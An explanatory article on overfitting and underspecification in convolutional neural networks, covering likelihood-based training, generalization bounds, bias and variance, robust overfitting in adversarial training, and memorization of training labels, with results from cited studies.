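# Overfitting and underspecification in convolutional neural networks, and their statistical causes

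## How a convolutional network is trained and tested

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a program that labels images by applying the same small learned filters at every position of an image. Training adjusts the filters until the network's labels agree as closely as possible with the labels on a finite set of example images. CNNs read handwritten characters in the 1990s and became the dominant method in computer vision after one won the 2012 ImageNet competition. A newer design, the transformer, now ranks above them on many leaderboards, but *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (2026) still lists both as common choices on edge devices (small computers near the camera that process its images), where CNNs respond quickly and use little energy.

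The ordinary process of training and testing a network can lead to two failures. Overfitting occurs when the network fits chance patterns in its particular training sample. Underspecification occurs when the sample does not determine which of many equally accurate networks training produces.

### Convolution, weight sharing and pooling

A computer stores a colour image as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns one stack of channels into another using filters, which are small grids of adjustable numbers called weights. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) describes the operation as a sliding window. At each position, the layer multiplies every filter weight by the input number under it and adds up the products to get one number of the output.

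A 3×3 filter with −1 down its left column, 0 down the middle and +1 down the right detects vertical edges. Over a patch of uniform brightness, the products cancel and the output is 0. Over a patch that is black (0) on the left and white (1) on the right, the output is 3. The filter detects vertical edges anywhere in the image because the same nine weights apply at every position. In a real network, training sets the weights. The network applies a non-linear function to each filter output, usually one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without this function, any number of stacked layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

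When the input has several channels, a filter has a separate 3×3 grid of weights for each, and the layer adds the results. A layer from 64 channels to 64 channels therefore has 64 × 64 × 3 × 3 = 36,864 weights, plus one additive constant per output channel, regardless of image size. A dense layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output numbers. Between two maps of 32×32 positions and 64 channels, each containing 65,536 numbers, it would have 65,536² weights, or about 4.3 billion.

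A convolution is a special case of a dense layer. Dumoulin and Visin write out a small one, from a 4×4 input to a 2×2 output, as a matrix of 64 entries, of which 28 are zero and the other 36 are the same nine weights repeated in each of the four rows. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, notes that tying so many weights together leaves more data for each remaining weight. In the layer above, each weight acts at roughly a thousand positions of every image. Neighbouring patches look alike, so one image provides far less information than a thousand independent observations, but the gain over a dense layer is still large. Sharing weights this way assumes that a pattern worth detecting in one corner of an image is worth detecting in the others.

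Pooling layers shrink the maps. Max pooling splits a map into patches, usually without overlap, and keeps the largest number in each; average pooling keeps the mean. With 2×2 patches, a 32×32 map becomes a 16×16 map. If the largest number moves within its patch, the output of max pooling does not change, which gives the network some tolerance to small shifts of the object.

Much of the experimental work on CNNs uses the ResNet family of networks and two datasets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced ResNets, with versions of 18 to 152 layers. Each small block of layers in a ResNet adds its input to its output, which makes very deep networks easier to train. The version of ImageNet used in that paper has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, plus 50,000 validation images on which researchers usually report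 their scores. CIFAR-10 is much smaller, with 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*).

### The loss as a likelihood

The last layer of a CNN produces one score per class. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. These numbers serve as probabilities, and p(y | x, w) is the one that the network with weights w gives to label y for image x. The cross-entropy loss on a training example is −log p(y | x, w), where y is the recorded label. If the network gives that label a probability of 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At a probability of 0.01 it is about 4.6, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

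Training looks for weights that make the average loss small, and this is a very old statistical procedure under another name. Maximum-likelihood estimation picks the parameters under which the observed data would have been most probable. If the labels are independent of one another given their images, the probability of all n of them together is a product, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

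likelihood(w) = p(y₁ | x₁, w) × p(y₂ | x₂, w) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, w)

−(1/n) log likelihood(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) = average cross-entropy loss

The logarithm preserves order and the minus sign reverses it, so the weights that minimize the average loss are exactly those that maximize the likelihood. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, likewise equates the two. Training a CNN is therefore an estimation problem like fitting a regression line, but with millions of parameters, and it has the usual problems of estimating many parameters from a finite sample. Only the labelled examples enter the quantity being minimized, unless the engineer adds a penalty. For instance, He and colleagues added weight decay, a small penalty on large weights, so their procedure was not quite pure maximum likelihood.

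People who use a classifier mostly care about its error, the share of images it labels wrongly when it picks the most probable class. Training minimizes the loss instead, because the loss changes smoothly with the weights and so shows which way to adjust them. A tiny change to the weights usually changes no label, so the error stays the same and can't be used to choose the adjustment.

### Stochastic gradient descent and the random seed

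The gradient of the loss is the list of its slopes, one for each weight. Backpropagation, an application of the chain rule of calculus, computes the whole list in one backward pass through the layers. Moving every weight a little against its slope lowers the loss. Doing this with the average over a million images would make each step very expensive, so stochastic gradient descent estimates the slope from an example picked at random. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write step k as

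wₖ₊₁ = wₖ − αₖ ∇fᵢ(wₖ)

where i is the randomly chosen example, fᵢ is the loss on it, ∇ stands for the gradient, and αₖ is the step size, or learning rate. Any single step may point in a poor direction, but the average over all possible choices of i is the slope of the full training loss.

Each training step generally uses a small batch of examples. Kaiming He and colleagues used 256 images per step, started with a learning rate of 0.1, divided it by ten whenever the error stopped falling, and trained for up to 600,000 steps, or about 120 passes (epochs) through ImageNet's training images. In each pass, they took a random crop from each image or its mirror image, so the network's input varied between passes. This kind of random alteration is called data augmentation.

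Bottou and colleagues point out that the path of such a procedure depends on the random draws as well as on the loss, the starting weights and the step sizes, which would be enough to determine the path of a deterministic method. The draws can affect where training ends because the loss of a deep network is non-convex, which means that it can have many separate valleys. Bottou and colleagues call the search for its global minimum intractable. Two runs on the same data can therefore finish with different weights, and with networks that disagree about some images. If the loss had a single lowest point, every path would end up near it with suitable step sizes.

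The random seed is the number from which the computer generates all of these draws. It determines the initial weights, the order of the images, the details of augmentation and, in networks that use dropout, which units are switched off at each training step. The initial weights have to be random because filters that started out identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, counts everything else in a run (architecture, data, optimizer, settings) as the training algorithm, which leaves only the seed to determine the outcome. This division is useful because it separates the engineer's deliberate choices from what was left to chance.

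Even with a fixed seed, two training runs can give different results, because graphics processors can perform the same additions in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. The effect on a single operation is tiny. *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (2021) reports 0.003% for one test, and notes that no seed controls this source of chance, which engineers can only switch on or off. But training amplifies the differences. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports runs on graphics processors in which the weights diverged within 100 steps even though everything else was the same.

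### Training error and true error

Statistical theory needs a model of where the images come from. The usual one supposes a probability distribution P over pairs of image and label, the training distribution, and takes every training image and every test image to be an independent draw from it. For a network h and n training examples, there are then two errors to keep apart:

training error: Rₙ(h) = the share of the n training examples for which h(xᵢ) ≠ yᵢ

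true error: R(h) = the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a fresh pair (x, y) from P

The difference R(h) − Rₙ(h) is the generalization gap. Lecture notes from Princeton University call this gap the "generalization error", but Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* uses that phrase for the true error.

The assumption has two parts, independence and a single distribution, and either can fail without the other. Independence fails when the images come in clusters, such as successive frames of one video. If an engineer shuffles the frames and then splits them into training and test images, nearly every test image has a close copy among the training images, and the score is a poor guide to performance on other videos. The single distribution fails when the source of the images changes. These are strong requirements for real data, but Dive into Deep Learning notes that without such an assumption,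 there is no reason to expect examples from one source to teach anything about another.

Nobody can compute the true error, since that would take infinitely many labelled images. The training error is easy to compute, but it makes the network look more accurate than it is, because training fitted the weights to the same images the error is measured on. Bottou and colleagues give the extreme case of a function that stores every training example with its label and answers arbitrarily on anything else. Its training error is zero, but its true error can be as high as that of random guessing.

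### What a held-out test score guarantees

Researchers estimate the true error R(h) on a held-out test set, which consists of labelled images not used in training. The network's weights are fixed before testing, so each test image is like one toss of a biased coin that comes up "wrong" with probability R(h). The share of wrong answers among m test images is therefore an unbiased estimate of the true error, with standard deviation √(R(1−R)/m). For a network with a true error of 5% and a test set of 10,000 images, the standard deviation is about 0.22 percentage points.

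An inequality due to Hoeffding gives a guarantee that holds for any true error and any size of test set. In the form that Bottou and colleagues state, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of the images,

|R(h) − test error| ≤ √( ln(2/η) / 2m )

At 95% confidence, this is 1.36 percentage points for 10,000 images, the size of CIFAR-10's test set, and 0.61 points for 50,000. The formula doesn't depend on the number of weights, so the guarantee is as good for a network with 60 million weights, roughly the size of the 2012 ImageNet winner, as for a straight line. The inequality doesn't apply to the training error, because it requires that the network be chosen without using the images it is scored on. For the same reason, it stops applying if engineers try many networks and keep the one with the best test score. Careful engineers make such choices using a third set of images, the validation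 set, and leave the test set for the end.

This guarantee is real but narrow. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a contract that covers only aggregate performance on future data from the training distribution. An average can hide frequent errors on a rare kind of image. If one kind makes up 2% of the distribution and the network gets half of those images wrong, these mistakes add only one percentage point to its error. The score also doesn't depend on how the network reaches its answers. Two networks with the same test error may rely on different cues, one on the shape of the animal and the other on the grass behind it. As long as the two cues occur together in the training distribution, testing on data from that distribution can't show which cue each network uses.

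The guarantee also applies only to the training distribution P. If the images in use come from a different distribution P′, there is a distribution shift, which can involve anything from the camera to the mix of objects photographed. Hoeffding's inequality then still bounds the error on P, but not the error on P′. Bounding the error on P′ requires a further assumption about how P′ relates to P, and extra test images from P cannot supply it.

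## Overfitting as fitting the noise in a finite sample

Almost every trained network has a lower error on its training images than on new ones. Overfitting is a more specific fault. A network overfits when it fits features of its particular sample in a way that raises its error on new data from the same distribution. "Raises" implies a comparison, usually with a smaller network or with the same network at an earlier point in training. A network h overfits relative to an alternative h′ if

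Rₙ(h) < Rₙ(h′) and R(h) > R(h′)

Underfitting is the opposite of overfitting. The network has missed a pattern that holds across the whole distribution, so a more flexible network or longer training would lower both training and test error.

Some researchers use "overfitting" to mean the generalization gap itself. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), for example, describes "natural overfitting" as the gap between training and test patterns. But a larger gap doesn't always mean a worse classifier. If network A gets 0% of its training images wrong and 5% of new ones, while network B gets 6% and 7% wrong, A has the larger gap but classifies new images more accurately.

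Failure under distribution shift is also distinct from overfitting. A network with 5% error on new images from one camera and 20% on images from another may not be overfitting, because the 20% is an error on P′, and overfitting concerns the error on P. More training images from P reduce overfitting but may not reduce the error on images from the second camera.

### A regression with twenty parameters

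Overfitting to noise is easiest to see in linear regression, because its expected errors have exact formulas. Here, each of the n examples in a sample has p input numbers and a label, which is a weighted sum of those inputs plus independent random noise with mean zero and variance σ². The inputs are fixed, so only the noise varies from one sample to the next. Least squares finds the weights that minimize the average squared error on the sample.

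The n labels form one vector in n-dimensional space. The predictions available to the regression fill a flat p-dimensional subspace (if no input is a combination of the others), and least squares projects the label vector onto it. The true signal already lies in the subspace. The noise lies partly inside it and partly outside, with an expected squared length of σ² in each of the n perpendicular directions. The regression therefore absorbs noise of expected squared length pσ² into its predictions, and the remaining (n − p)σ² is the training error before averaging:

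expected training error = σ²(n − p)/n = σ²(1 − p/n)

Now draw fresh labels for the same inputs. The absorbed noise has no relation to the new noise, so it is simply a mistake in the predictions, and its pσ² adds to the nσ² of the new noise:

expected error on fresh labels = σ²(n + p)/n = σ²(1 + p/n)

With p = 20 parameters, n = 100 examples and noise variance σ² = 1, the training error is 0.8 and the error on fresh labels is 1.2. The true weights would have an error of 1.0 on both. Bach (2020), in *Learning theory from first principles*, gives the excess of the fresh-label error over the noise as σ²p/n, or 0.2 here. Statisticians call the difference between the training and fresh-label errors, 2σ²p/n or 0.4 here, "optimism" (*From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, 2017).

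The example so far has a gap but no overfitting, because there is no other model to compare with. Suppose that only five of the twenty inputs affect the label. A regression on those five has a training error of 0.95 and an error of 1.05 on fresh labels. The twenty-input regression fits the sample better but predicts worse, so it overfits. If the other fifteen inputs do affect the label, leaving them out adds an amount B to both errors, and the larger regression predicts better whenever B exceeds 15/100. With 10,000 examples, B would only need to exceed 0.0015. So twenty parameters can be too many or too few, depending on the noise, the number of examples and the strength of the patterns.

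Test images are usually new, and expected error is somewhat higher on new inputs than on old inputs with fresh labels. For normally distributed inputs with mean zero, the expected error on new inputs is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), or about 1.25 in the example.

Counting parameters works for least squares, but other fitting methods need a more general measure. For normal noise and methods whose predictions change smoothly with the labels, *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* gives

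optimism = (2σ²/n) × Σᵢ E[∂ŷᵢ/∂yᵢ]

where ŷᵢ is the prediction for training example i. Each term measures how far that prediction moves when its own label moves. The sum is p for least squares, zero for a method that ignores the labels, and n for one that reproduces every label exactly. A method with many weights can have a small sum if no single label has much influence on its own prediction.

### Bias and variance

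The bias-variance decomposition extends the calculation to other learners. Fix one input x with label y = f(x) + ε, where ε is noise. Let f̂(x) be the prediction after training on a random sample and f̄(x) its average over all such samples. Then

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (f̄(x) − f(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²]

The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. They come from writing y − f̂ as ε + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂) and squaring it. The cross products average to zero because the noise in a new label is independent of the training sample and f̄ − f̂ has mean zero by definition.

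In the regression on all twenty inputs, the bias is zero and the variance, averaged over the inputs, is 0.2. Dropping inputs lowers the variance and may introduce bias. Typically, an underfitted model has high bias and an overfitted model has high variance. For a CNN, the average should run over random seeds as well as samples, since the seed also changes the prediction.

The bias-variance decomposition is exact for squared error, but the number of wrong labels doesn't split into an equally simple sum. Variation between training sets adds mistakes on images that the network labels correctly with most training sets, but it can remove some mistakes on images that the network labels wrongly with most of them.

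### Choosing the best of many classifiers

Statisticians also explain overfitting as an effect of selection. Suppose 1,000 classifiers each label 100 two-class images by flipping coins. Each has a true error of 50%, but their measured errors vary by chance with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and the best of them will typically get only about 34 images wrong. Its expected error on new images is still 50%. Training is also a search for low error on one sample, over a far larger set of candidates.

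Hoeffding's inequality, which the previous section applied to a test set, limits how misleading the search can be. For one classifier chosen in advance, the chance that its training error differs from its true error by more than t is at most 2e^(−2nt²). For M classifiers chosen in advance, the chance that this happens to any of them is at most M times as large. Setting that total equal to η and solving for t gives, with probability at least 1 − η,

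|R(h) − Rₙ(h)| ≤ √( ln(2M/η) / 2n ) for all M classifiers at once

The bound covers every candidate, so it covers whichever one training selects. For a million classifiers, 50,000 images and 95% confidence, it is 1.32 percentage points, against 0.61 for a single classifier. The increase is small because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates, M. But a network with d weights, each stored as a 32-bit number, has up to 2^(32d) possible settings, so ln M is about 22d. With 50,000 images, the bound passes 100 percentage points at roughly 4,500 weights, so it is uninformative for larger networks.

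This count treats two settings as different candidates even if they label every image alike. Rademacher complexity avoids the problem by measuring how well a class of classifiers can fit random labels. Give each of the n images a label sᵢ of +1 or −1 by coin flip, and find the classifier in the class H that agrees best with the flips:

ℜₙ(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢh(xᵢ) ]

A single fixed classifier has a complexity of 0, and a class that can match any labelling has a complexity of 1. If the best classifier typically matches 60% of the flips, the complexity is 0.2. Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, state the resulting bound for two-class problems, which holds with probability at least 1 − η:

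R(h) ≤ Rₙ(h) + ℜₙ(H) + √( ln(1/η) / 2n )

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit labels assigned by coin flips. These labels contain nothing to learn, so a class that fits them well can fit noise, and a low training error on real labels is then weak evidence of a low true error. Large CNNs can fit randomly assigned labels almost perfectly, so their Rademacher complexity is near 1 and the generalization bound based on it is useless.

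Becker and Risse tested whether reducing this capacity helps a CNN. They trained a Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer, on CIFAR-100, a dataset similar to CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes. They also gave each image one of ten random labels and trained a single extra layer to predict it from the network's final features. The extra layer's accuracy approached 100%, although the features had not been trained for this task. When they added a penalty that removed this information from the features, accuracy on the random labels fell, but test accuracy did not improve. They interpreted this as a challenge to classical theory, but acknowledged that the memorization may have moved to earlier layers. The result suggests that the capacity to fit noise is a poor guide to which of two CNNs will be more accurate. It doesn't contradict the bound, since lowering an upper limit on the error doesn't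 necessarily lower the error.

### Weight sharing and the training curve

Weight sharing lowers a network's variance because it leaves far fewer weights to estimate than a dense layer has, and more data to estimate each one. Sharing can also add bias if the useful pattern depends on position, as it might in passport photographs, where the eyes are always in about the same place.

Even with weight sharing, a convolutional network can have millions of weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) classified CIFAR-10 images using Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million weights. The smallest network has 120 weights for each image in the original CIFAR-10 training set.

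The network does not use all this freedom from the first step, however. Gradient descent on a linear regression shows why. Starting from zero, and with half the average squared error as the loss, the weight along each principal direction of the inputs covers a fraction

1 − (1 − αλⱼ)ᵏ

of the distance to its least-squares value after k steps. Here α is the learning rate and λⱼ is the average squared size of the inputs along direction j. With α = 0.1 and k = 50, a direction with λ = 1 is 99% of the way there and one with λ = 0.01 only 5%. If the large directions carry most of the signal, early steps fit mainly signal, and later steps fit directions where noise makes up more of what remains. Over the run, the sum of sensitivities in the optimism formula rises from zero to p.

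This produces the textbook training curve, in which training error keeps falling while error on new data falls to a minimum and then rises. In early stopping, engineers use a validation set to locate the minimum and end training near it. The formula is only an analogy for CNNs, which are not linear models, but engineers look for the same curve when training them.

The validation loss can rise during training while the validation error stays level or even falls, because the loss depends on the probability given to the correct label, while the error counts only wrong predictions. If a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.4 and chooses a wrong one, the cross-entropy loss on that image is about 0.9. If further training lowers the probability to 0.01, the loss rises to about 4.6, but the image still counts as one mistake.

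### Robust overfitting in adversarial training

In ordinary image classification, the curve often fails to turn upward, and it is common practice to train for as long as possible. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found a setting in which CNNs plainly overfit. Adversarial training prepares a network for attacks that alter an image slightly to change its label. At each step, an algorithm searches for the small alteration that most increases the loss on each training image, and the network trains on the altered images:

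minimize over w: Σᵢ max over allowed δ of loss(w; xᵢ + δ, yᵢ)

On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by at most 8/255 of its range. The robust test error, meaning the error on test images under attack, reached 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate. It then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust error on the training images kept falling. The images still came from the training distribution, so this was overfitting and not distribution shift. Three other datasets gave the same pattern:

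| Dataset | Largest pixel change | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographs of house numbers) | 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

The ImageNet row is the least precise. It comes from further training of networks that other researchers had released, and the final error varied by about 9 points between epochs.

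Over the same period of the CIFAR-10 run, the error on unaltered test images fell from 13.9% to 13.4%, so the network overfitted as measured by robust error while improving slightly on unaltered images. The lowest errors in the table come from the checkpoints that did best on the test set, which could exaggerate the later rise. To check how much this mattered, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used them to choose when to stop training a smaller ResNet. The resulting robust test error was 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set, so selection explains very little of the rise.

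One of two explanations tested in later work is that robust classification needs more data than CIFAR-10 provides. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) added images from a generative model while keeping the number of training steps the same. The drop in robust accuracy between the best epoch and the last was 9.19 points without the extra images, 4.90 with 100,000 of them, 1.37 with 200,000, and 0.16 with 500,000. This is the direction the p/n formula predicts, but the generative model had been trained on the same CIFAR-10 training set, so its images were not independent draws from the training distribution.

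The other explanation is label noise. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argue that an attack can make an image more ambiguous, or more like another class, while the image keeps its original label. To test this, they altered a fixed set of 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a network on them in the ordinary way. The network overfitted when the alterations were fairly large, but not when they added random noise instead, even at a much larger scale. Bartoldson and colleagues later found independent support in a small study with human judges, in which about 10% of the attacked images no longer fitted their original labels. The label-noise account also explains why robust overfitting is milder when the permitted change is only 2/255, as *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports.

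The two explanations are compatible. In the regression, fitting the noise adds σ²p/n to the expected test error, so more examples reduce this error and noisier labels increase it. The formula also predicts that error grows with the number of parameters, which matches robust overfitting less well. Rice and colleagues found that their widest networks had the lowest robust error, both at the best checkpoint and at the end of training, although robust error rose between those two points at every width. They concluded that robust overfitting is separate from double descent, in which test error falls again as a network grows. Dong and colleagues disagree, because they saw robust error fall again after about 1,000 epochs in a fairly large network. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) still calls robust overfitting a central failure mode of adversarial training, which early stopping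 and weight averaging only partly relieve.

### The prediction for networks with more weights than images

As the number of parameters in the regression approaches the number of examples, the training error goes to zero and the error on fresh labels for the same inputs goes to 2σ². The error on new inputs rises much more steeply. With 100 examples, normally distributed inputs and σ² = 1, the expected error is 11 at 90 parameters and 99 at 98. Once there are more parameters than examples, infinitely many settings of the weights fit the sample exactly. Least squares then does not determine a unique solution, and the formula no longer applies.

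CNNs with millions of weights and 50,000 training images are far past that point, and the capacity bounds offer no guarantee for them. If the pattern below that point also holds above it, a CNN that fits every training label, including the wrong ones, should fit all the noise in its sample. It should then label new images much less accurately than a smaller network that mislabels some of its training images.

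## Memorization of training labels

A CNN that fits every training label has fitted the wrong labels too, and it can't have inferred those from the other images. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, built a definition of memorization on this point. Train the network many times on a sample S, with a different random seed each time, and many more times on S with example i left out. The memorization score of example i is the difference that its presence makes:

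mem(i) = P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S) − P(h(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without i)

Suppose a set of animal photographs contains a single kiwi, with the label "bird". All 20 networks trained with the photograph label it correctly, but only 3 of 20 trained without it do. The photograph's memorization score is the difference between these two rates, 1 − 0.15 = 0.85. A typical sparrow photograph scores close to 0, because networks can learn to label it correctly from the other sparrow photographs.

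If memorizing a training photograph of a kiwi helps the network recognize other kiwis, its error on new images falls, so the memorization is not overfitting. A photograph of a truck labeled "bird" could have the same memorization score, but fitting it is more likely to raise that error. Interpolation, an exact fit to every training label, is a property of the whole training set. A network that gets 1% of its training labels wrong doesn't interpolate, but it may still have memorized the kiwi. And if each class consists of a thousand nearly identical photographs, a network can interpolate without memorizing any of them.

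An example left out of training serves as a test example, so the average memorization score equals the expected generalization gap, apart from a negligible correction for training on n − 1 examples. A network with 100% accuracy on its training images and 86% on new ones has an average score of about 0.14.

### Random labels and random pixels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, had already forced networks to memorize. They trained the same networks once on the true labels and once on labels that they had drawn at random for each training image and then kept fixed. A random label has no connection with its image, so a network can fit it only by memorizing it. The runs in the table used no data augmentation, dropout or weight decay:

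| Network and dataset | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (a CNN), CIFAR-10 | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet (a CNN), CIFAR-10 | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| Dense network with three hidden layers, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 52.4% | 100% | 10.5% |
| Inception V3 (a CNN), ImageNet | 99.5% | 59.8% | 95.2% | 0.1% |

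Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate for random labels as for true ones, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The CNNs also fitted the training set perfectly when each image's pixels were scrambled in a different order, or when the images were replaced with random noise. They began to fit these images sooner than real photographs with random labels, possibly because random images are less alike than photographs of one class.

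The experiment shows that a generalization bound cannot explain the smaller gap with true labels if it depends only on the architecture, the number of images and the training settings. These are the same in both runs, so the bound has the same value in both. To hold for the small Inception network with random labels, it must allow for a gap of 90 percentage points, although the gap with true labels is only 14. The Rademacher bound of the previous section fails in this way, as do bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one example can change the trained network, whatever the labels are. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) makes the same point in reverse: if the networks that training can reach formed a simple class, the random labels should have produced a high training error, and they did not.

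Explicit regularization does not explain the difference either. With random crops and weight decay, the small Inception network reached 89.1% on CIFAR-10, about three points more than without them. On ImageNet, the full set of regularizers raised accuracy by 18 points, but the network still reached 59.8% over 1,000 classes without them. Inception V3 also fitted about 91% of the random ImageNet labels with dropout and weight decay. The small AlexNet, however, failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10 when trained with weight decay.

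Zhang and colleagues also proved that fitting arbitrary labels takes surprisingly few weights. A network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can produce any outputs on n distinct inputs of d numbers each. The construction has three steps:

1. Project every image onto one direction, chosen so that no two images land on the same point. This takes d weights and puts the images in order along a line.
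2. Give each image a hidden unit whose output is zero up to a threshold just before that image's point and rises from there. This takes n thresholds. The first image activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on.
3. Set the n output weights in the same order. Each one corrects the output at its own image and leaves the outputs at all earlier images unchanged.

For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images of 3,072 numbers, that makes 103,072 weights. The small Inception network has 1.6 million.

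Zhang and colleagues randomized varying shares of the CIFAR-10 training labels. The networks still fitted all the labels, but test error rose steadily with the share randomized, up to the 90% expected from random guessing. Fitting wrong labels therefore worsened generalization, as the statistics of noise predict, but the networks still used whatever true pattern remained.

### Patterns before noise

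In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) compared how networks learn real data and noise. They trained a dense network for one epoch from each of 100 random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. With real data, it got many examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With random inputs, error rates varied between examples no more than they would by chance. They infer that the easy real examples fit simple patterns that training reliably finds in the first epoch. With real inputs and random labels, error rates varied more than they would by chance, so the networks still made some use of shared patterns.

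They also trained CNNs on CIFAR-10 and counted the validation images for which a slight change to the image could change the network's predicted label. A network trained on noise had many more of these images, which indicates a more complicated function. Together, the results suggest that a network trained on partly wrong labels learns the common patterns first and then makes its function more complicated to fit the exceptions. The linear regression in the previous section behaves similarly when the signal lies in the directions in which the data vary most.

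Noise and useful patterns can also end up in different layers. Zhang and colleagues had left augmentation out of their random-label runs, and Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, put it back. They trained a ResNet with 18 layers on CIFAR-10 images with random labels, applying random crops, flips, colour changes and blends of two images. The network eventually fitted all the random labels. They then removed its last layers and classified each test image by a vote among the 20 training images with the most similar features, this time using the true labels:

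| Training of the network | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|
| None (random initial weights) | 40.6% |
| Random labels, no augmentation | 12.4% |
| Random labels, with augmentation | 76.2% |
| True labels, no augmentation | 83.6% |
| True labels, with augmentation | 91.3% |

Anagnostidis and colleagues call memorization benign if the vote does better than it would with an untrained network. They attribute this to augmentation, which produces too many versions of each image for the network to memorize separately. The network has to learn what the versions of one image have in common, and such features also help to distinguish cats from trucks. The last layers then attach the random labels. Neither the loss nor the vote improved for as many as 3,000 epochs. The network's own predictions were still useless because its final layers gave random answers, so the result applies only to the features.

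### The long-tail argument

Experiments with random labels show that CNNs can memorize training labels, but they don't explain why memorization would be necessary on real data. Feldman argues that for many natural datasets, any learner must memorize labels to come close to the lowest possible error.

His argument has three premises. The first is that a class contains a few common subtypes and a great many rare ones. "Bird", for example, covers many species, seen from different angles and in different surroundings. The second is that a learner often cannot label a subtype reliably until it has seen an example of it. The third is that learning the label of one example improves predictions on the rest of its subtype. If all three hold, memorizing the label of a subtype that appears once in the training set improves accuracy on new images when the subtype makes up about 1/n of the distribution,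 where n is the number of training examples, because more of its images will probably turn up. If the subtype is far rarer than that, memorizing its label achieves almost nothing.

The last premise is that a learner cannot tell from a single example whether its subtype is one of the more common ones or very rare. In one of Feldman's distributions, n/2 subtypes each have a frequency of 1/n and n²/2 subtypes each have a frequency of 1/n². In a sample of n = 1,000 images, about 184 of the more common subtypes and 500 of the very rare ones appear exactly once. To get the benefit of memorizing the 184, a learner has to memorize all 684.

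Feldman expresses the cost of refusing as

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the network gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

where α is the frequency of a subtype, and the averages run over the frequencies that the learner considers possible. The ratio τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subtype that has appeared exactly once. For 50,000 images and 50,000 subtypes, with the i-th most common having a frequency proportional to 1/i, τ₁ is about 0.47/n and about 17% of the images are the only ones of their subtype. A learner that guesses among ten classes on those images gets nine-tenths of them wrong, so it loses 0.17 × 0.47 × 0.9, or about 7 percentage points. The best possible error in this example is about 15%.

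The argument extends to wrong labels. If an example is the only one of its subtype, and its recorded label is more likely to be right than any other, fitting that label is the best choice, even though some labels fitted this way will be wrong. In a well-represented subtype, the correct label can be learned from the other examples, and memorizing a wrong one can do harm.

Feldman's conclusion that memorization is necessary depends on how frequent the subtypes are. If every subtype is either common or far rarer than 1/n, then by his own calculation, not memorizing adds negligible error. The conclusion also depends on the learner, because, as he notes, the subtypes depend on the features the algorithm uses and need not match human categories. A network with better features might recognize its first kiwi as a bird, so memorization can be called necessary only for a given kind of learner.

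### Tests of the long-tail argument

Measuring the leave-one-out score directly for 50,000 images would take millions of training runs. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) estimated it with far fewer. They trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet, each on a random 70% of the training set, so about 600 networks were trained without any given image. Comparing the networks trained with and without an image gives an approximate score for that image, and the same 2,000 networks can be used for every image. They did the same with 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100.

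About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a memorization score of at least 0.3. The high-scoring images were a mixture of unusual examples, outliers and mislabeled images. Removing the 32% lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing a random set of the same size, so the memorized images contributed only a little more to test accuracy than average ones.

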